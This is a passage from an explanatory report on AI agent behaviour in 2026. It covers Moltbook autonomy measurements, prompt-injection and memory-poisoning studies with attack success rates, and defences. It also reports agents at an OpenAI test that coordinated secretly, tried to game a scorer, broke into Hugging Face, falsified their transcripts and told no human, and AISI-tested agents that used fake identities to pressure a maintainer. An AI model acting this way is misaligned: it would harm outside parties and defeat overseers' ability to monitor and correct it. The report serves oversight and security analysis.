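The revised version adds each theme's decline in popularity as evidence that people were keeping the themes going. This is its main reason for classifying hostility to humans as human-driven. But "my human", a phrase that the study traces to Moltbook's own instructions, declined more steeply than the religion or the talk of consciousness, so a decline after the restart is not a reliable sign of a human author. Themes could also have declined because topics go out of fashion, or because the mix of posts shifted towards promotion after the restart.

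People compared the talk of secret languages on Moltbook to a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots drifted away from English. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), those bots changed their language through reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour helps reach a goal, but the cause on Moltbook was almost certainly different. A Moltbook post about inventing a secret language may just be a post on a popular topic.

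People could in principle steer many agents by prompting one and letting the others respond. The first version estimated that human influence halves after about 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, but the curves behind this estimate track features such as length, not influence. In the revised version, posts from human-influenced accounts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65 and replies to those 16, but replies tend to be shorter than posts on any forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of the threads with comments had no replies to any comment, which is a better reason to doubt that one post steered many agents in conversation.

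### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The clearest case of people steering accounts on Moltbook is a group of four, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, that made 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's first dataset, about 32%. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment is easy to see.

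The four accounts commented within seconds of each other on hundreds of posts. Independent agents would be unlikely to do that, so somebody had probably set up the accounts to work together. The study attributes them to one person. However, their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean, according to the revised version, that there were several operators or that one operator used many different prompts.

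The four accounts may have dominated Moltbook for a day, but they did not write 32% of all its comments. By 10 February, the site's counters showed 3.86 million comments, of which the revised study had collected 11.6%. If the four accounts made no comments beyond those in the dataset, they wrote about 3% of the total.

The four accounts soon almost stopped commenting, and their share of collected comments dropped to 0.5%. The revised version attributes this to an intervention by the platform. Other accounts partly replaced them, including one that posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart. A person had probably written a script with a three-second delay, although the timing method would treat such regular posting as a sign of autonomy. Li kept comments out of the CoV calculation, partly because these accounts would have distorted it.

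A few accounts can also give a false impression of agents in general. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) examined posts from April and May 2026 in which an author spoke for AI agents as a group, for example about threats they faced or rights they were owed. Of the 227 authors in their sample, 26 made such claims, and two made 44% of the claims. Cha and Kim could not tell whether these authors were pursuing a strategy or had prompts or training that favoured the subject, and they could not verify that all the accounts were AI.

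### What Moltbook itself told the agents to write

Agents got instructions from Moltbook as well as from their owners. The site's SKILL.md file, which agents read when they joined, included suggestions to share something they had helped "your human" with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. Holtz found the phrase "my human" in about 9.4% of early messages. The phrase probably reflects the site's suggestion rather than how agents feel about their owners.

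The revised version matched only 2.46% of posts to these suggestions, using fixed phrases such as "agent life" and "being an AI". That figure probably understates their effect, because an agent that takes up the suggestion to discuss its life could write about memory and consciousness without using any of the phrases. Its post would then be counted as having arisen without the site's help. Matching posts received almost five times as many upvotes as the rest.

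Moltbook also revised its instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six edits and compared activity before and after each. On 8 February the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. On 14 February it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and such posts there fell by 83%. Around 1 March it rewrote the checklist that agents follow on each visit, adding a line against posting "just because it's been a while", and the number of posts per day fell by 48%.

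The researchers conclude that hard limits and checklist steps work, but general encouragement does not. For example, SKILL.md had always recommended upvoting, but comment upvotes rose only after the March checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, and then only from 4.4% to 4.8% of comments.

These comparisons have no control group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. Cryptocurrency posts fell while overall activity was also shrinking, so their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The March comparison has just four days of data after the change. Still, the drop in new agents' activity is too large and sudden to be chance, and it fits a cap that the site itself enforced.

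So an agent could act without prompting from its owner and still be following a company's instructions on how often to visit, what to discuss and which community to use. Every posting example in the archived files used the community called "general", and 63.4% of all posts appeared there. Li's classes don't account for this influence, because they count an agent that follows the site's checklist on schedule as autonomous.

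### How much an outsider can infer

Public traces can support some conclusions about groups of accounts. Thousands of actions less than a second apart show that software is posting. Repeated 12-second gaps between posts from the same four accounts are good evidence of coordination. If thousands of agents suddenly change their behavior on the day the site edits its instructions, that suggests the edit caused the change, especially if the new behavior matches the new text.

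Conclusions about one agent and its owner are much weaker. Suppose 90% of human-prompted agents have irregular timing, and 60% of unattended ones do too, because of closed laptops, quiet hours and timer changes. If we initially consider an agent equally likely to be either, irregular timing raises the probability of human prompting only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and without them Li's percentages can't be converted into a number of human-run agents.

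Timing also doesn't show who decided what a post says, which is the kind of control that matters most for judging it. An account that posts every four hours might publish a reflection on its own consciousness at 2 p.m. The owner may have written the text a week earlier and scheduled it, put "write about consciousness" in SOUL.md, or kept the default file and left the agent to act on Moltbook's suggestion to discuss agent life. The public would see the same words at the same time in all three cases.

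As with MJ Rathbun, distinguishing between them would require the owner's files and session transcripts. Moltbook's own records could help with a narrower question, such as whether a request came from the agent's usual computer or from somebody using a stolen token. Text and timestamps alone can't rule out the stranger for any post made while the database was open.

The timing method would be fairly easy to test. A first test could use Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents, since nobody was dictating their posts. If the method classed most of them as human-influenced, its 54.8% figure would mean little. A fuller test would add agents that people prompt by hand and agents that post prewritten text on a schedule, and check whether the CoV distinguishes the three groups.

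## When other people's text redirects an agent

A Moltbook agent takes instructions from its operator's files and the site's files, but it also reads strangers' posts, and all of this text reaches the model in one context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agent software combines instructions and data this way by design. A stranger can exploit this with planted instructions, text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

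OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*. But the markers are only text, and the model still has to work out how to treat the content between them.

This is especially hard on a forum, because the operator wants the agent to react to what it reads. The charity agent should answer a post that asks what a mosquito net costs. But if a post asks agents to open a link or remember a piece of advice, the right response depends on what the operator would want, which the instruction files may not cover.

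### What agents come across on Moltbook

For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February 2026, to measure how much harmful text is on the site. A language model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. It labelled most of these (12.88% of all posts) "manipulative", a category that includes fear appeals and false authority. When the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and they warn that it may include too much.

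The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed those posts. The 3,378 posts included scams and attempts to make agents hand over login keys, install untrusted skills or run commands on their operators' computers.

Even if only 1.48% of posts are malicious, an agent that reads all day will probably encounter some. The agents in Wilson and colleagues' experiment fetched 25 posts a session. If malicious posts were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in each batch would be 1 − 0.9852²⁵, or about 31%.

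10a Labs also reports that people can get past Moltbook's check for agents by solving the problem by hand or giving it to a model. The paper cites two spam campaigns on 31 January as examples, but it also says Moltbook introduced the check in early February. The campaigns therefore show what happened without the check, and we don't know how many people got past it later.

Two accounts, probably run by one person, posted 7,179 messages in those campaigns, 4,999 of them in a single minute. One campaign contained planted instructions meant to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts. If the classifier flagged all 7,179 messages, the two accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful posts in the dataset.

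*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of activity on Moltbook. It found that planted instructions made up 3.7% of attacks, while social engineering, which works through trust and persuasion, made up 31.9%. Posts with hostile content drew six times as much engagement as ordinary posts. These figures show what people tried and what got a response, but the study did not measure whether agents complied with the posts.

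### A harmless link

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* comes closer to measuring this. Zenity sells security products for AI agents. Its researchers published Moltbook posts linking to their own harmless page, which logged each visitor's internet address. In under a week, the page had more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States. Zenity's product page gives lower figures, over 900 addresses and 1,400 visits, for what appears to be the same campaign.

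The study counts each visit as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link. The log isn't enough to confirm this, since several agents can share an address, and a curious person or an ordinary web crawler could also have opened the page. The study's conclusion refers to "hundreds" of agents.

The success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many agents saw the posts. A new post stayed near the top of the feed for roughly five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the site every 30 minutes would have a one-in-six to one-in-three chance of seeing any given post. The thousand addresses could represent most of the agents that saw a post or only a small share.

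Opening a link is also a mild action, and few operators would have told their agents not to do it. The result is good evidence that strangers' posts can make many agents act outside the forum. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have done serious damage the same way. That may be right, but agents would probably have refused a harmful request more often. In the company's own lab tests, agents largely ignored simple planted instructions.

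### From a forum post to the agent's memory

A stranger can also influence an agent without giving it a command. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang and colleagues had five OpenClaw agents browse a private copy of Moltbook during their heartbeat cycles. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. The agents came across a post with a false claim. The post recommended a software version with a known security flaw, promoted a financial product with a hidden weakness, or cited an academic paper that didn't exist. A user then gave the agents a task where the claim mattered.

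When agents did the task straight after browsing, the most persuasive version of the posts misled them in 47% of trials on average. The paper's headline figure of "up to 61%" matches the result for the agent with a bold personality. An agent whose SOUL.md made it sceptical was misled in only 17% of trials, so a general instruction greatly reduced the problem here without removing it. Giving agents access to web search lowered the average only slightly, to 44%.

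The researchers then tested whether the false claims lasted across sessions. Before ending the first session, the user asked the agent, with varying explicitness, to save what it had learned. The user then gave it the task in a new session, so the claim could affect the answer only if the agent had saved it to long-term memory. In one version the agent was sent directly to the false post, and in the other the post appeared in a feed of 20. The table shows the results without web search.

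| Request to save notes | Sent to the post: claim saved | Sent to the post: agent misled later | One post in 20: claim saved | One post in 20: agent misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request naming MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

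The last two columns are closer to ordinary browsing. The percentages are consistent with 45 trials per row, so 17.8% is eight trials, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 31%. Web search helped more in a fresh session, where it lowered the 75.6% rate to 42.2% and the 17.8% rate to 11.1%.

None of the false claims reached long-term memory unless the user asked the agent to save something. But in some OpenClaw set-ups, a model also saves notes automatically before the software summarises a long session, and these trials may have been too short to trigger that. The study used only one small model and one version of OpenClaw, from 24 January 2026.

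### How well models resist planted instructions

The best models now ignore most planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to OpenClaw, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The rates therefore exclude attempts where the agent complied openly.

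Even if each attempt to redirect an agent has only a 0.5% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds. OpenClaw warns that attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time against the best defences.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a live machine with its own email, chat accounts and cryptocurrency wallet. Across 169 cases, planted instructions succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time, depending on which of five models the agent used. Instructions from strangers in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with every model. The most resistant model followed planted instructions in only three of the other 154 cases (about 2%), which used emails, documents, web pages and code repositories.

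An agent fetches Moltbook posts as text, much as it does web pages, so the group-chat result may not apply there. But OpenClaw lets operators restrict who may address an agent, and those who also connect theirs to a public chat should do so.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

*ASTELD* (2026), which includes a case study of OpenClaw, concludes that the available defences mostly limit the damage from an attack. They still can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted data.

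One partial substitute, which OpenClaw recommends, is to have a second agent without tools read untrusted content and pass a summary to the main agent. A planted instruction may fool the second agent, but that agent has no tools to carry it out. This requires extra model calls, and the main agent has to write its replies from a summary instead of the thread itself.

The summary can still contain a false claim. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL, a stricter system in which the model that plans actions does not receive the outside text. Planted instructions almost never worked in these tests, even without CaMeL. False data succeeded in 49.1% of cases without CaMeL and 25.0% with it. For the charity agent, a wrong price for a net could pass from the thread into the summary and then into a post.

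Another defence is to limit permissions. *ActGuard* (2026) compares several methods on simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, using the older model GPT-4o-mini. Filtering the agent's tools cut the attack success rate from 51.07% to 5.89%, but it also cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 46.67% to 6.67%. Marking outside text as untrusted barely helped, with 48.21% of attacks still succeeding. Repeating the user's request after the outside text lowered the attack success rate to 34.82% without hurting ordinary tasks.

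A forum agent needs fewer tools than a shopping assistant, so its operator can probably remove most of them without making it much less useful. The charity agent has to read and post on one site, and doesn't need a wallet, an email account or a way to run commands. If it has none of these, a planted instruction can't make it send money or leak emails. The instruction can still make it post something, because the agent needs permission to post.

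Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters incoming text and then checks each action before it runs, blocking suspicious ones or sending them to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every attack in their tests and interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless actions. But they designed it around these tests, and they caution against treating the result as a general safety claim.

Results for human approval are less complete. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of attack scenarios, depending on the model, and up to 91.5% once the researchers added an approval layer. They did not test it with real operators, so the 91.5% does not account for reviewers who are tired or approve everything.

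Combining several defences helps, but many attacks still succeed. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, cut successful attacks from 67.2% to 29.6%. Part of that drop came from other differences, such as SeClaw lacking some features that attackers could exploit. More settings also give an operator more chances to make mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's permission rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, and that users may weaken them.

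The most direct way to address the memory problem is to keep public browsing out of long-term memory. OpenClaw can run each scheduled check in a fresh session, separate from the operator's conversation, though this is not the default. According to its earlier documentation, isolated sessions also greatly reduce the cost of each run. But the agent then lacks what the operator has recently told it.

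A separate session doesn't necessarily stop the agent from writing to its memory files. OpenClaw similarly notes that an agent in an isolated email session keeps its tools and its access to the workspace. The operator would also have to block writing to memory during browsing, but then the agent couldn't learn anything useful from the forum. Zhang and colleagues suggest isolated sessions as a remedy but didn't test them, so nobody knows how far the rates in the table would fall.

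### Following sound instructions to a bad result

Strangers write much of what an agent reads, and some of that text can end up in its memory. So an agent can act on a stranger's text instead of its operator's instructions, even when those instructions are sound.

Planted instructions can make the charity agent abandon its operator's instructions, but false information can lead it to post errors even while it follows them. Suppose the operator tells it to state only accurate prices, and it reads in several threads that a net costs half the real price. It saves the figure and repeats it a week later. A stricter instruction to be accurate would not help much, because the agent already treats the figure as accurate. The operator would do better to supply a price list and have software reject any post with a different price.

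It can also be hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. As long as the session transcript exists, the operator can look up which post the agent read. But a note in MEMORY.md may contain the false price without its source, and the agent may then present the price as something it knows. MJ Rathbun's operator had similar trouble tracing the combative lines in SOUL.md. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source of each memory entry, which would at least let an operator find and delete everything the agent had saved from a particular post.

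## Agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

On Moltbook, the text that could pull agents away from their instructions came from strangers' accounts. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI redirected one another during a test of how well the company's models could attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

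Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Its three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. OpenAI's own technical report also covers the months before the attack and the company's response. The investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims, so most of what we know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI.

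### Stuck on impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise names a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions allowed only the named flaw and said that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so it could measure everything the models could do.

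ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution, according to METR. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This fits the office tests by Lee and colleagues, in which agents broke more rules when prompted to keep going.

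The agents found a universal cheat within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. They could work out the correct flag for any exercise without using the named flaw. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI didn't run one, and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

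A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that the public version of ExploitGym penalises flags obtained by a route other than the intended one.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By these labels, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not inspect the labels closely, and think the two main motives were often hard to separate.

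OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Which explanation is right affects what would have prevented the attack. If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better might have helped, but agents that already had the correct flag would have kept looking for information about the scorer.

No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

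### What people noticed, and when

The table combines the two reports. The agents' isolation had already failed once before the runs that led to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
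| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from the agents made the service unavailable | After a second alert, responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and replaced it, which erased the messages |
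| 7 July | New ExploitGym runs started | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet and found working Hugging Face logins | OpenAI had not yet discovered the new board |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
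| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI found the link, told Hugging Face, stopped the evaluation and disclosed its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier sightings as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders already knew then that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the wider network.

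According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand how important the messages were. The company therefore had the information, but it had not reached the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack slowed early on 12 July because many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not establish why they stopped.

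Hugging Face had good records of the breach but could not tell whose agents were responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and knew that an autonomous agent system had carried them out. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the operator only by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins. Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

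The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His judgement is about OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out that the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

### What changes when agents can read one another

A shared board lets every agent use what any one of them discovers. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some system. If they work alone, an average of 1.2 agents will get in. The chance that at least one finds a way in is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and if the agents share everything, all 1,200 can then use it.

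On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face, another repeated it and posted instructions, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. The share of them taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have helped only briefly.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, so only a small minority used the board. Those that found it were mostly stuck and already looking for ways to cheat, which makes it hard to say how much the board changed their behaviour. But without the other agents' messages, most of them would have had no reason to think about Hugging Face and no way to break in.

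Work on the board could also outlast the agent that started it. The founding agent was running low on its budget, the amount of computation it could use, when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The founder gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

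These assignments resemble planted instructions, but the sender wasn't an attacker, and the recipients usually shared the sender's aim. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this training carried over to the improvised board.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They ran experiments on themselves that could crash their run or end it early, and reported what they learned. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result might save hundreds. An operator who assumed each agent would pursue only its own score would not have expected this behaviour.

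The agents on the board also took over some of the operator's authority. One agent, which had gained access to a stranger's email account, considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had not objected to breaking into Hugging Face, and had itself discovered the exposed logins and the first way into the company.

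Agents could also use the group as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, but neither agent told a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

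### Why separate reviews can miss the group

Reviewing each agent's record separately may not reveal what the agents are doing together. In one transcript, an agent changes its plan on the morning of 11 July. In another, an agent posts a password, and in a third, one tests a file it received. Each event is suspicious, but a reviewer needs to see all three, and several hundred more, to recognise an organised attack.

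The investigators had this problem too. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they had about 285 selected transcripts and thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen because the agents in them had used the board. The investigators could then trace almost any message to its author, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of the newcomer that had taken over the founder's work.

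Some signs of trouble are visible only when the agents are viewed as a group. The outage on 4 July came from the combined traffic of many agents. A chart of the outside sites the agents were contacting would have shown the jump from 20% to over 90% on 11 July, even if nobody had read a transcript. An operator can also monitor the places where several agents can write. On OpenAI's service, more than 90% of the non-message entries in the affected area also seemed to concern cheating.

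Reviewing the agents one by one would probably have exposed this attack, because many wrote openly in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which models check agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after learning what to look for, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Detection would not have been enough anyway, because the company got an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

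Subtler cooperation would be harder to catch. A commenter in the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* discussion expects that future coordination will not be obvious from any single transcript, even when the monitoring system sends the right alerts. One employee may handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and will mostly read summaries written by other models, which may make the agents' behaviour sound better than it was.

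Three people investigating for METR had six days, which was not enough to read more than 70,000 messages and files, along with transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer played down the deception because the other agents on the board had approved.

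The agents also tampered with their own records, replacing the true result of an action with a false one in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small tests in which the agents hoped to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record. A transcript is good evidence for an operator only if the agent cannot alter it.

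### What the reports recommend and what OpenAI changed

METR's investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so their report mostly describes events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had urged AI companies a few weeks earlier to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how the agents' motives arose. METR said independent researchers should ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

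Critics on LessWrong questioned how independent this investigation was. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions and could remove non-public information. The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. But OpenAI invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete, and they state that they disclosed in the report any removal that mattered to their conclusions. I think the report is reliable on what the agents wrote to one another, but we can't tell from it whether the same thing has happened elsewhere in the company.

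OpenAI's main technical recommendation is to use several independent barriers, so that one failure does not let an agent escape. It has restricted network access across its research systems and put high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network isolation. It is also extending monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, where the attack and the earlier incidents took place.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. On-call teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

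OpenAI will now list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an alert. This addresses the failure in early July, when responders fixed the technical fault without recognising that the messages mattered. When OpenAI published the report, it was also developing tools to stop all agents of a given type at once, and to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

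Unlike the Hugging Face attack, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a rate at which single agents go beyond their task, though only under unusual conditions. AISI ran agents on two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. These actions occurred in ten of the runs, or about 8%.

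With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. That split also depends on how many runs each model had and how many actions came from the same run, so it does not show that one model is eight times as risky as the other.

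Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into approving it. MJ Rathbun had attacked the maintainer Shambaugh under its own name, so he at least knew he was dealing with one account. A maintainer who hears from several apparently unrelated people may take their agreement as evidence that the code is good.

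The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. It then ended the tests. But the runs had started three days earlier, and the agents could contact people outside without anyone's approval.

AISI had made the conditions permissive on purpose. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI also acknowledged that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI listed this among five possible contributing factors.

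The 8% figure does not carry over to ordinary use. The agents' task was to attack something, so attacking the wrong target was a much smaller step than it would be for an agent that answers forum posts. The filters that might have blocked such actions were off. The figure also applies to a whole run at a difficult challenge, which is not comparable to one short visit to Moltbook. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* also notes the special testing conditions.

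The rate for ordinary agents is probably far lower, but nobody has measured it, and these agents act very often. Even if the rate were a thousand times lower, at 0.008% per session, an agent running 400 sessions a week would have about a 3% chance of at least one such action each week.

The test is better evidence of what the models can do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated. If a government institute that specialises in testing models did not foresee an agent inventing several people to support its own code, few operators would think to forbid it.

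### Forbidding an action and removing the ability

AISI's agents had internet access and no stated limits on its use. OpenAI's agents had a stated limit, the rule about the named flaw, and were supposed to have no internet access. Both sets of agents acted against outsiders. In OpenAI's case, the instruction and the technical barrier both failed, so technical barriers don't always work when instructions fail.

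Instructions do have an effect. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products, rather than the sparse instructions used for research. These were preliminary experiments by the company itself, but a reduction that large would matter a great deal to someone running a single agent.

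An instruction that most agents obey helps less when someone runs thousands of agents that can share what they find. Suppose an instruction reduces the number of agents that would break in from 1,000 to ten. If one of the ten succeeds and posts the method, the others no longer have to find it themselves. Or suppose each of 700 agents has a 99% chance of obeying a prohibition. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. But agents on a shared board don't decide independently, and reading that others have disobeyed probably makes the next agent less likely to obey.

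A working barrier applies to all the agents, whatever they have read. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen logins on 13 July, the agents still running lost their access at once, whether or not they agreed with the decision. One noted that its login was invalid and posted on the board that this line of work was dead. Another considered creating a new login, found that it lacked the access, and decided to wait.

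But as with posting on Moltbook, a barrier works only if it covers every route. When OpenAI replaced the compromised service in early July, it erased the messages and blocked the routes it knew about. The internal research model had been in training while the first board existed, and its agents built a new board within two days of the replacement. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

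The owner of a personal assistant faces the same choice. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may log in to the owner's bank to check a payment, and the owner says no. When the software summarises the conversation, it can omit that refusal, like any other instruction given in chat. If the owner disconnects the bank and cancels the assistant's login, the assistant can't use that login even if the summary omits the refusal. The owner would still have to check whether the password is also in an old email the assistant can read.

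## What platforms and the law require of operators

Owners who disconnect a bank account from an assistant protect only themselves. The people an agent writes to can't change its permissions and often can't reach its operator. For protection, they depend on the platform where the agent acts and on the law. A service called iLands, whose agents filled strangers' inboxes in September 2026, is a useful test of both.

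### The iLands emails

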